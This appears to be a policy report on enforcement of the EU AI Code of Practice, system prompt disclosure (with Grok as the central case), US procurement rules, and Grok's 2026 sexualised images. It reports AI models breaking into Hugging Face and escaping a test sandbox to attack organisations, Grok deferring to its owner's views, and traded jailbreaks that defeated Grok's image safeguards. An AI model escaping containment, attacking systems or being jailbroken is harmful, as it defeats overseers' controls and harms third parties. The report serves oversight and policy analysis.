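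For each relevant evaluation, the report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs (Measure 7.3). With five samples, the Office can spot unrealistic questions or odd grading, but it can't confirm a failure rate. If 10% of the answers in an evaluation contained dangerous advice, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five samples did. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance rises to 95%, and the Office would need 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The Office can ask for more samples, and the provider must then supply a "sufficiently large number".

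Providers must keep more detailed records of the model's architecture, how it fits into products, the evaluations and the safeguards. They must keep these records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and hand them over on request (Measure 10.1). If a model causes serious harm years after its release, investigators should still be able to read the original tests.

The public gets much less. A provider must publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks (Measure 10.2), and it may remove commercial secrets and details that would help attackers. It doesn't have to summarise the report publicly if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. CSET criticises this part of the Code for greatly limiting public scrutiny. Outside researchers who suspect a provider's red-teaming was weak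 may have no document to check.

### A calendar for one model

Suppose that a signatory releases its most capable model so far on Monday, 1 March 2027.

| Date | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Approve its framework, if it hasn't already done so |
| 1 March 2027 | Release the model and give the AI Office the Model Report |
| 22 March 2027 | Deliver the full report, if it used the permitted delay |
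| 1 September 2027 | Deliver an updated report, unless an exception applies |
| 1 March 2028 | Finish assessing whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it |
| 1 March 2037 | Keep the detailed records at least until this date |

The preparations start well before February. A public call for external evaluators and the testing itself could take 20 business days each, or eight weeks in total. The provider must also run lighter tests during development, at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

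The Model Report is due by the time of release, but the AI Office doesn't have to approve it. People in Europe could therefore be using a new model before any official has read the report, whereas in China the filing comes before the launch.

The provider can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The provider must then immediately send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The interim report does not have to include the detailed test results, so the model could be in use for three weeks before the Office sees them.

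The six-monthly update applies only to a provider's most capable models. The Code lets the provider skip it if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every systemic risk. A company that often releases stronger models may therefore rarely write a routine update, though each new model needs its own assessment and must be covered by a Model Report.

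Some events require an update sooner. If giving the model a web browser would materially change what it can do, the provider must complete a full new assessment before users get the browser. If outsiders publish a jailbreak that defeats the main safeguard, the provider must update the report within a "reasonable amount of time". The Code doesn't specify a number of days, although a working jailbreak may be more urgent than a new feature. Serious incidents, near misses and better testing methods can also trigger an update. The provider must give the Office the updated report within five business days of approving it.

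Incident reports have tighter deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

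The framework assessment is due every twelve months, or earlier if the provider has reason to think the framework no longer works or its staff aren't following it. The assessment must list every departure from the framework since the last one and the reasons for each departure.

### The AI Office's powers

Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and Article 88 of the Act requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. For the first year the Office could ask providers for information, but it could not compel them to give it until 2 August 2026.

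If the Office doubts, for example, a provider's claim that its model is of little use to hackers, it can demand the test records. If these don't settle the matter, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also take either step after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 outside experts. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission's draft rules for such tests provided for access through programming interfaces and to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

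If the tests confirm the Office's doubts, it can require the provider to improve its safeguards or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The two sides can negotiate first. Christoph explains that if the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case, much as it does in competition law.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider that withholds information or refuses access to its model.

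### From dialogue to formal requests

Since 2025, the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice". It planned to continue or even intensify them after August 2026, and to use its formal powers where dialogue was not sufficient.

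Two incidents soon tested that approach. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from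 stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release.

These questions follow the Code closely. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, but said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

The Commission took a harder tone in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that providers should get their advanced models under control. He also mentioned the power to recall a model. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously raised this power in public in connection with specific incidents.

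In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If that account is right, voluntary cooperation had failed to produce basic information about two of the year's most prominent safety failures.

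By late November the Commission had followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission may open a formal investigation next. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

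Any case would have to settle whether the Act applies. Lawyers dispute this because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during tests, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code partly supports this view, because its signatories undertake to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to use measures such as sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to stop models from copying themselves elsewhere. The Code is voluntary and helps companies follow the law, but it can't extend that law. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore accept that it fell short of the Code and still argue that the Commission has no power to fine it.

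### Self-declarations and staffing

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that sells it. The provider defines the acceptable level of risk, designs the main tests, chooses the external evaluators and writes the report. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, such as those about training compute or evaluation results. They also want it to follow up its requests with its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

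The Office has some ways to catch a false or careless report. An external evaluator's findings may contradict it, and the random samples may look wrong. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission also announced a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with providers. An engineer who knows that the company left a bad result out of its report can now tell the Office directly. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for such a channel. The tool works only if someone inside knows about the problem and is willing to risk reporting it.

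Checking reports properly also takes skilled staff. The Office had 145 employees in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the new enforcement work, but they depend on the 2027 budget. The drafters wanted 100 people in the safety team alone. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which used higher pay, faster hiring and direct approaches to candidates to attract experts from leading AI companies.

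Whether 38 is too few depends largely on how many companies they supervise. The drafters assumed that the safety chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 providers. That would mean two to eight safety team members per provider, which seems enough to read reports and ask good questions, but too few to repeat the tests. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the drafters also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or exempts weaker models, its staff will have to spend time on models that are no longer among the most advanced.

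A small office has good reasons to begin with dialogue. Testing methods are still developing, and the provider's engineers know their model better than any official does. If a red team missed an obvious kind of attack, a meeting may get the test repeated much sooner than a legal case would. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, so they have at least agreed on what to discuss. Dialogue is also less likely to cause a political fight. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

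Outsiders can't judge whether the dialogues work. The Commission presents them as a way to improve providers' practices, but in its description it doesn't name any safeguard that a provider strengthened as a result. Christoph also warns that if early talks produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. He draws a more hopeful lesson from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others early on, and platforms took the law more seriously even though none of the cases led to a fine in the first year.

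Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that called for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The six-month mark falls in early February 2027. Touzet also wanted the Office to focus its limited resources on the few companies that develop the most capable models.

Dialogue is useful for resolving disagreements about method, such as whether a red team had enough time, but much less useful for checking whether a reported result is true. To check results, the Office could pick one or two evaluations at random from each Model Report and repeat them on the model itself, much as a tax authority audits a sample of returns. Even 38 people could manage a few such checks a year, perhaps with help from the Scientific Panel, and no provider would know in advance which of its results the Office would test.

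## Disclosure of system prompts: Grok, the EU Model Report and US federal purchasing

A signatory of the EU Code must include its system prompt in the Model Report. An official can read a prompt in a few minutes, whereas checking a red-team result takes skill and computing power. It is harder to know whether the reported prompt is the one in use, as the case of the chatbot Grok showed in 2025.

### Grok's prompts in May and July 2025

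Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and runs a version that replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, this bot began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, which directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

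xAI disclosed neither who had made the change in May nor how. Grok itself told users that its prompt required it to accept the genocide story as real, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that a chatbot is not a reliable source on its own instructions. The company promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.

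Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. This time xAI blamed an update that had accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

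To find the cause, xAI ran "ablations", which means removing parts of the prompt to see what changes. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the three instructions that the company identified:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
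- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the post.

A reviewer might well have approved the last two instructions, but xAI said they led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its core values and to match the tone of threads, even hateful ones.

The published prompts gave no warning of this. On 10 July, before xAI had explained itself, Willison guessed that the main cause was a published line instructing Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Two days later xAI blamed the other instructions. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published history. xAI's staff updated the public copy by hand, so it could differ from the live prompt without anyone noticing. Careful readers had therefore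 probably been studying the wrong text, though they could use the archive to discover this once xAI had named the lines.

### What signatories must give the AI Office

Measure 7.1, point 4, of the Code requires the provider to specify how it intends the model to operate. The provider must state the model's principles, how the model should prioritise different principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse. Point 4(d) also requires "providing the system prompt".

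Under the Code's text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, the AI Office, a regulator, receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security law requires, and EU confidentiality rules protect its contents. A provider that has to publish a summary need only describe the risks and safeguards at a high level, so it can keep the system prompt secret. Because xAI signed this chapter of the Code, it must give the Office Grok's system prompts whether or not it keeps publishing them.

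The Code doesn't specify which prompt a provider must submit if it uses several. Alan Chan of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) that signatories must submit the prompts for all of their own products that use the model. Chan's reason is that the specification is meant to help the Office judge whether the provider's safeguards fit the risks. A single prompt could mislead the Office. For instance, Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user tried to force a partisan answer to a political question, but the prompt for its API, the interface through which other companies build on the model, had no such instruction. An official who saw only the chat prompt might think this protection applied everywhere.

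Chan also relies on a recital in which the Code's signatories recognise that risk assessment should consider the software into which a model may be integrated. But the same recital begins by stating that the chapter is relevant only for providers of models "and not AI systems", which a provider could use to argue that the prompts of its individual products are outside the Code. Chan's reading still seems better, because another recital calls for interpreting every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Even if that reading is wrong, the Office could probably request the prompts under Measure 10.1, which requires providers to keep a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems.

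Chan turns the whole of point 4 into a rubric for officials:

| What the specification must contain | A reason for the Office to ask questions |
|---|---|
| All intended behaviour that significantly affects systemic risk | The provider advertises a model that works on its own, but the specification doesn't mention autonomy |
| Principles with enough detail to judge the risk | A ban on helping to build chemical weapons leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them |
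| How the model should handle significant conflicts | Nothing explains what happens when honesty would mean revealing dangerous information, or when a web page contains instructions that contradict the user's |
| System prompts for all of the provider's products that use the model | A product is missing, or the submitted prompt differs greatly from one that outsiders have extracted |

The word "significant" keeps the work manageable. OpenAI's specification has more than 30 principles, and Chan counts more than 800 possible conflicts between pairs of them. That count looks too high unless there are at least 41 principles, since 30 principles make only 435 pairs. But even 435 conflicts would be too many for any company to document usefully.

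### One model, three products

Suppose a provider sells the same model through a website, a phone app and an API, and a bank uses the API to run its help desk.

| Where people use the model | Instructions before the first message | If one prompt is enough | On Chan's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Refusal rules, political balance, descriptions of tools such as web search | Submitted | Submitted |
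| Phone app | The same rules, plus a request for short answers | Not submitted | Submitted |
| API: the provider's own text | Refusal rules only | Not submitted | Submitted |
| API: the bank's text | How to answer questions about accounts | Not submitted | Not submitted |

If the provider has to disclose only one system prompt, it can choose the website's, which has the most safeguards. On Chan's reading, the Office also learns that API customers get no instruction on political balance. The Office doesn't see the bank's prompt under either reading. Chan considers this unavoidable, because a provider can't foresee what its customers will write, and the customers may have no duties under Article 55.

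An API can have a prompt that its customers don't know about. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, which meant OpenAI was supplying the date in a hidden instruction. When he added his own instruction to speak French, the model gave the correct date in French, so his instruction hadn't replaced OpenAI's. A website can also have several prompts. OpenAI wrote special system instructions to create ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students instead of giving them the answers.

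The Code defines a system prompt as instructions and other information that a model receives "before a user interaction begins". Descriptions of the model's tools seem to fit that definition if the model gets them at the start, but text that the software inserts later does not. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, for example, can automatically add instructions at the end of a turn to keep the model working towards a goal. A provider could move an important instruction from the opening prompt to a later message like this and still truthfully submit "the system prompt" without it. The Office could close this gap by asking for all standing instructions a product gives its model, whenever they arrive.

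### Checking that a prompt is the one in use

Chan suggests that the Office ask signatories whether their prompts are up to date, compare those prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted, and request documents on how each company prevents unauthorised changes.

The first check depends on the company's honesty and its knowledge of what is running. Extracted prompts provide independent but often poor evidence. In July 2025 a user appeared to extract part of the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, but Willison couldn't tell whether the text was real or the model had found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a web search. Change-control documents look most useful for preventing a repeat of May 2025, when somebody bypassed the review. They would help with July's failure only if the controls also covered old text that a software update can bring back.

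The Office could go further now that it has the power to test models. It could ask the provider for a log of the prompts that were live on a few randomly chosen dates. It could also ask the public product and the model running under the submitted prompt the same questions. Answers vary by chance, so it would have to repeat each question many times. A large and consistent difference would suggest that the public product uses a different prompt.

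The timing of updates is a bigger problem. Chan argues that the submitted prompt must match the one in use, because the Code defines it as text that the model receives. But a signatory only has to update its Model Report early if something materially undermines its case that the systemic risks are acceptable. A provider could reasonably decide that most wording changes don't do that, and perhaps that hateful replies on a social network don't either. Even when an update is due after an accidental change, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete it, so a change as short as the Grok update of July 2025, which lasted 16 hours, could end before the report is updated.

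### Prompts as evidence of neutrality in US purchasing

The US government has addressed system prompts through its purchasing rules. On 23 July 2025, two weeks after the MechaHitler posts, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be neutral, and developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can show they meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents.

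Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, and the memo is known as M-26-04. It sets two levels of disclosure:

| Level | Subject | What the vendor provides |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, for every language model | Basic documents | An acceptable use policy; model, system and/or data cards (summaries of training, risks and test scores); guides or tutorials for users; a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles |
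| Enhanced, if the agency decides it needs more | Training and operation | Steps that affect factual accuracy; system-level prompts, particularly on incomplete, contradictory or debatable information; types of output that filters restrict; use of red-teaming to check continuously for bias; training or development outside the US, with the activity and country; changes made to comply with rules from any government other than the US federal government |
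| Enhanced | Evaluations | Results and methods of the vendor's bias tests; benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy |
| Enhanced | Controls for the agency | Tools such as adjustable instructions; tools for comparing outputs or models; features that show the sources of an answer |
| Enhanced | Changes by a vendor that didn't develop the model | Any prompts, classifiers, fine-tuning or filters that the vendor added |

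The memo mentions system prompts only at the enhanced level, so an agency can buy a chatbot without seeing its prompt. It suggests that models for public use may justify further questions. Even then, the prompt goes to the agency, and a citizen who uses the chatbot may not see it. This is in tension with the neutrality principle, which allows a partisan instruction if the user can readily see it.

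If a company changed its system prompt to satisfy the AI Office or a US state, a US federal agency could ask it to declare the change under the item on other governments' rules.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should make the relevant disclosure terms material to the contract, so that they can end it if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", before using any option to extend them. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply its terms there too. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

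Merve Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls this last provision a "massive loophole" because most of the major providers already had contracts. xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, so that deal could run until about March 2027. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was among the groups that warned the budget office that Grok violated the president's own order. They cited Grok's statements on white genocide and the Holocaust. The government still kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok also objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that users' complaints usually go to the vendor instead of the government.

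### From disclosure to testing: the GSA clause

The most visible result of the order so far is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles. On request, they would have to hand over existing documents, such as system cards and descriptions of known biases and bias-testing methods. The government could also run its own tests on the system as its staff used it, without revealing the questions.

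A revised draft in June was stricter only about the two principles. It dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors would have to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. CGP (2026), a coalition of companies that sell to the government, objected that most contractors only use a model or build it into a larger system, and generally can't guarantee that the model is neutral. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir also objected.

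The final version mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in partisan judgments, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. The government keeps the right to test for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend use of the model at any time.

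Contractors must also report a material change within seven days if it materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less truthful. A new system prompt could easily do any of these. If an accident like Grok's in July 2025 happened to a government chatbot, the contractor would have to report it, though the notice might arrive after the problem was over. The reporting rule is more useful for catching bad changes than a copy of the prompt from the day of the sale.

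The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again. GSA's right to run its own tests partly addresses Hickok's complaint about self-evaluation, but only if the government uses that right.

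### What providers publish now

Few companies publish their system prompts voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight providers in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts for their leading models. In March 2026, Chan also reported that Anthropic and xAI published theirs, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not. In April, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products.

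xAI hadn't deleted its archive, but the archive seems to have gone stale. The company, which now appears on GitHub as SpaceXAI, had last updated its prompt collection on 18 November 2025, according to its page there in September 2026. It had updated three of its other projects that same September. Perhaps Grok's prompts didn't change for ten months. Given how often xAI edited them in 2025, it is more likely that the public copy no longer matches.

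| Provider | Chat products | API and coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes prompts for the Claude website and phone apps, with a record of changes | No published API prompt; the coding tool Claude Code was closed source in December 2025 |
| xAI | Prompts for Grok's chat and X bot, last updated in November 2025 | API prompts in the same archive |
| OpenAI | None for ChatGPT as of March 2026 | Instructions for the coding tool Codex are public |
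| Google DeepMind | None for Gemini as of March 2026 | No published API prompt as of March 2026 |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | None as of November 2025 | None as of November 2025 |
| Mistral | Not covered in these surveys | Prompts for the coding tool Vibe are public |

A provider's openness can vary from product to product. OpenAI publishes its coding tool's instructions but not ChatGPT's, while Anthropic does roughly the opposite. Anthropic's published prompts also leave out the descriptions of the tools available to Claude, as the Future of Life Institute notes. Chan presumes that Anthropic publishes no API prompt because there isn't one, but the company hasn't said so explicitly. A regulator should ask providers to state when a product has no prompt, so that readers of the report can tell whether a prompt doesn't exist or was withheld.

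### Should the public see the prompts?

Publishing system prompts lets people outside the company notice changes that officials would probably miss. Willison turned Anthropic's archive into a version history and used it to write detailed notes on the changes between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The AI Office's 38 safety staff could hardly do this for every revision of every product. Publication would also let outsiders check OpenAI's promise about objectivity.

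Companies have commercial reasons to keep prompts private. A good prompt can amount to a whole new feature, as with ChatGPT's study mode, whose prompt OpenAI wrote with the help of teachers and education experts. But secrecy gave that prompt little protection. Willison asked ChatGPT for it in several ways and got the same text each time, and a competitor could have done the same.

Published prompts can also help attackers, because a list of forbidden topics shows them what they have to get around. Grok 4's published chat prompt reveals little by naming ransomware among the things the model must not help with, since anyone would expect that rule. A detailed description of which chemistry questions a model should treat as suspicious would be more useful to a poisoner. Developers should therefore publish prompts with narrow redactions for such passages and give the AI Office the full text. They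 should also publish each prompt automatically when it goes live, as Willison recommended to xAI in July 2025, because a public copy that staff update by hand can give false reassurance.

The most serious limitation of disclosing system prompts is that much of a model's behaviour comes from training. After Grok's July posts, the developer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, doubted that a prompt alone could explain them, arguing that small prompt changes don't make other companies' models produce Nazi content. Musk partly agreed. After several hours trying to fix Grok through its prompt, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

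Another fault in Grok 4 that month is a clearer example, because a reader of the system prompt then in use would have had little chance of predicting it. When users asked for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and looked for the company's view in order to match it. xAI fixed the problem by adding a line to the prompt that instructed Grok to rely on independent analysis.

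Prompts are still worth disclosing because they let testers separate the effects of the instructions from those of training. xAI found the three lines behind the July posts by running the same model with and without those lines. An outsider would need the exact prompt and access to the model without any hidden instructions to repeat such an experiment.

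## Grok's sexualised images in early 2026 and what regulators demanded

Five months after xAI corrected Grok's prompt, the chatbot began producing sexualised pictures of real people on X. The cause this time was a new feature that let users edit photographs. Many of the resulting pictures were non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude depictions of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. Some appeared to show children.

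### From launch to restriction

X introduced the feature on 29 December 2025. The Independent reported that users could remove the clothes from people in real photos, put them in bikinis or pose them in sexual positions. A short written request was enough. Users often started with an ordinary photo that somebody had posted online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Elon Musk joined in at first, reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis (The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*).

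X first responded publicly in early January, when its Safety account warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as other offenders, and X gave the same statement to journalists who asked about the images (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). On 5 January Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X and gave it a chance to explain how the images had spread so widely.

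X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation three days later. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. Indonesia and Malaysia had meanwhile become the first countries to block the chatbot.

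### How many images there were

AI Forensics published the earliest count, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), on 5 January. It covered more than 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* explains that the requests were posts on X that mentioned Grok, starting from 25 December. Later in January, The New York Times (2026) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated totals for the whole of X. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's figures.

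| Who counted | Images covered | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |
| The New York Times | Grok's posts over nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million, over 11 days | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million |
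| CCDH | Same sample | Sexualised images that appeared to show children | 0.5% | 23,000 |

CCDH's main figure has little sampling error because the sample is large. It classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualised. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.34 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 points either way, or some 30,000 images on the estimate of three million. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 sampled images. Each represents about 230 images on X, which gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

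CCDH's definitions matter more than its sampling for interpreting the estimate. It classed an image as sexualised if it showed a sexual position, revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or bodily fluids, so the picture of Musk in a bikini would count. The definition applies whether or not the person consented or was real, so three million is not a count of victims or of illegal images. CCDH also used AI to help classify the images, and the margin of error above doesn't include the AI's mistakes. Still, if only a tenth of the total showed real people who hadn't consented, Grok would have made about 300,000 such images in 11 days.

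AI Forensics, which used Google's Gemini model to estimate age, found that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times CCDH's share for children. The two figures are compatible because AI Forensics counted everyone who looked that young, including 18-year-olds and children in ordinary clothes.

### Retests of the fixes

Restricting the feature to paying users reduced the number of people who could make the images and may have made offenders easier to trace, but it didn't change what Grok would generate for those who paid. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable", as reported in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

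The 14 January measure was better aimed because it dealt with the edits themselves, but it had two gaps. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after X had restricted the feature on its own site. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) described X's promise as applying in jurisdictions where such editing is illegal, so the result of a test might depend on the tester's country.

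X also had to remove the images that already existed. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible in posts on 15 January. If the sample was representative, about 6,700 such images were still public across X. Engadget reported that some images could still be reached through a direct link after the posts containing them were deleted.

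Reuters later tested Grok and found that it still made sexualised images of people, even when users stated that the people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Consent is usually hard for software to judge from a photo, but these users had said there was none, so that difficulty does not excuse the safeguard's failure.

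In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)). This is mainly evidence of a failure to remove images, since users could have made them before the January fix. But guides to getting around the restrictions were also publicly available, which suggests that users could still make new ones.

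xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, a subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX. It says that it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". Virginia alleges that the companies failed to respond promptly when users openly traded jailbreaks. The company's records could help to settle this: they should show when staff learned of each jailbreak, when they fixed it and whether they tested the fix on every version of Grok.

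### What the authorities asked for

The temporary blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia were the fastest of the strong measures. A government can block a service without first establishing which safeguard failed. Investigations take longer. In January, The New York Times also listed investigations in India and the United States. The main British, European and American cases rest on very different laws.

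| Authority or claimant | Legal ground | What it asks for | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | A risk assessment, and proportionate measures that X can choose | Open; no provisional decision by mid-October 2026 |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | A risk report before deployment, and measures to reduce the risks | Still undecided in early December 2026 |
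| UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Data protection law | Lawful use of personal data, and appropriate safeguards | Investigation opened on 3 February 2026 |
| Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection laws | In Virginia, penalties for misleading claims about safeguards | Lawsuits filed on 23 November 2026 |
| Jess Asato, a British MP | Civil claim in the High Court | An order to build permanent safeguards into Grok | Claim reported in July 2026 |

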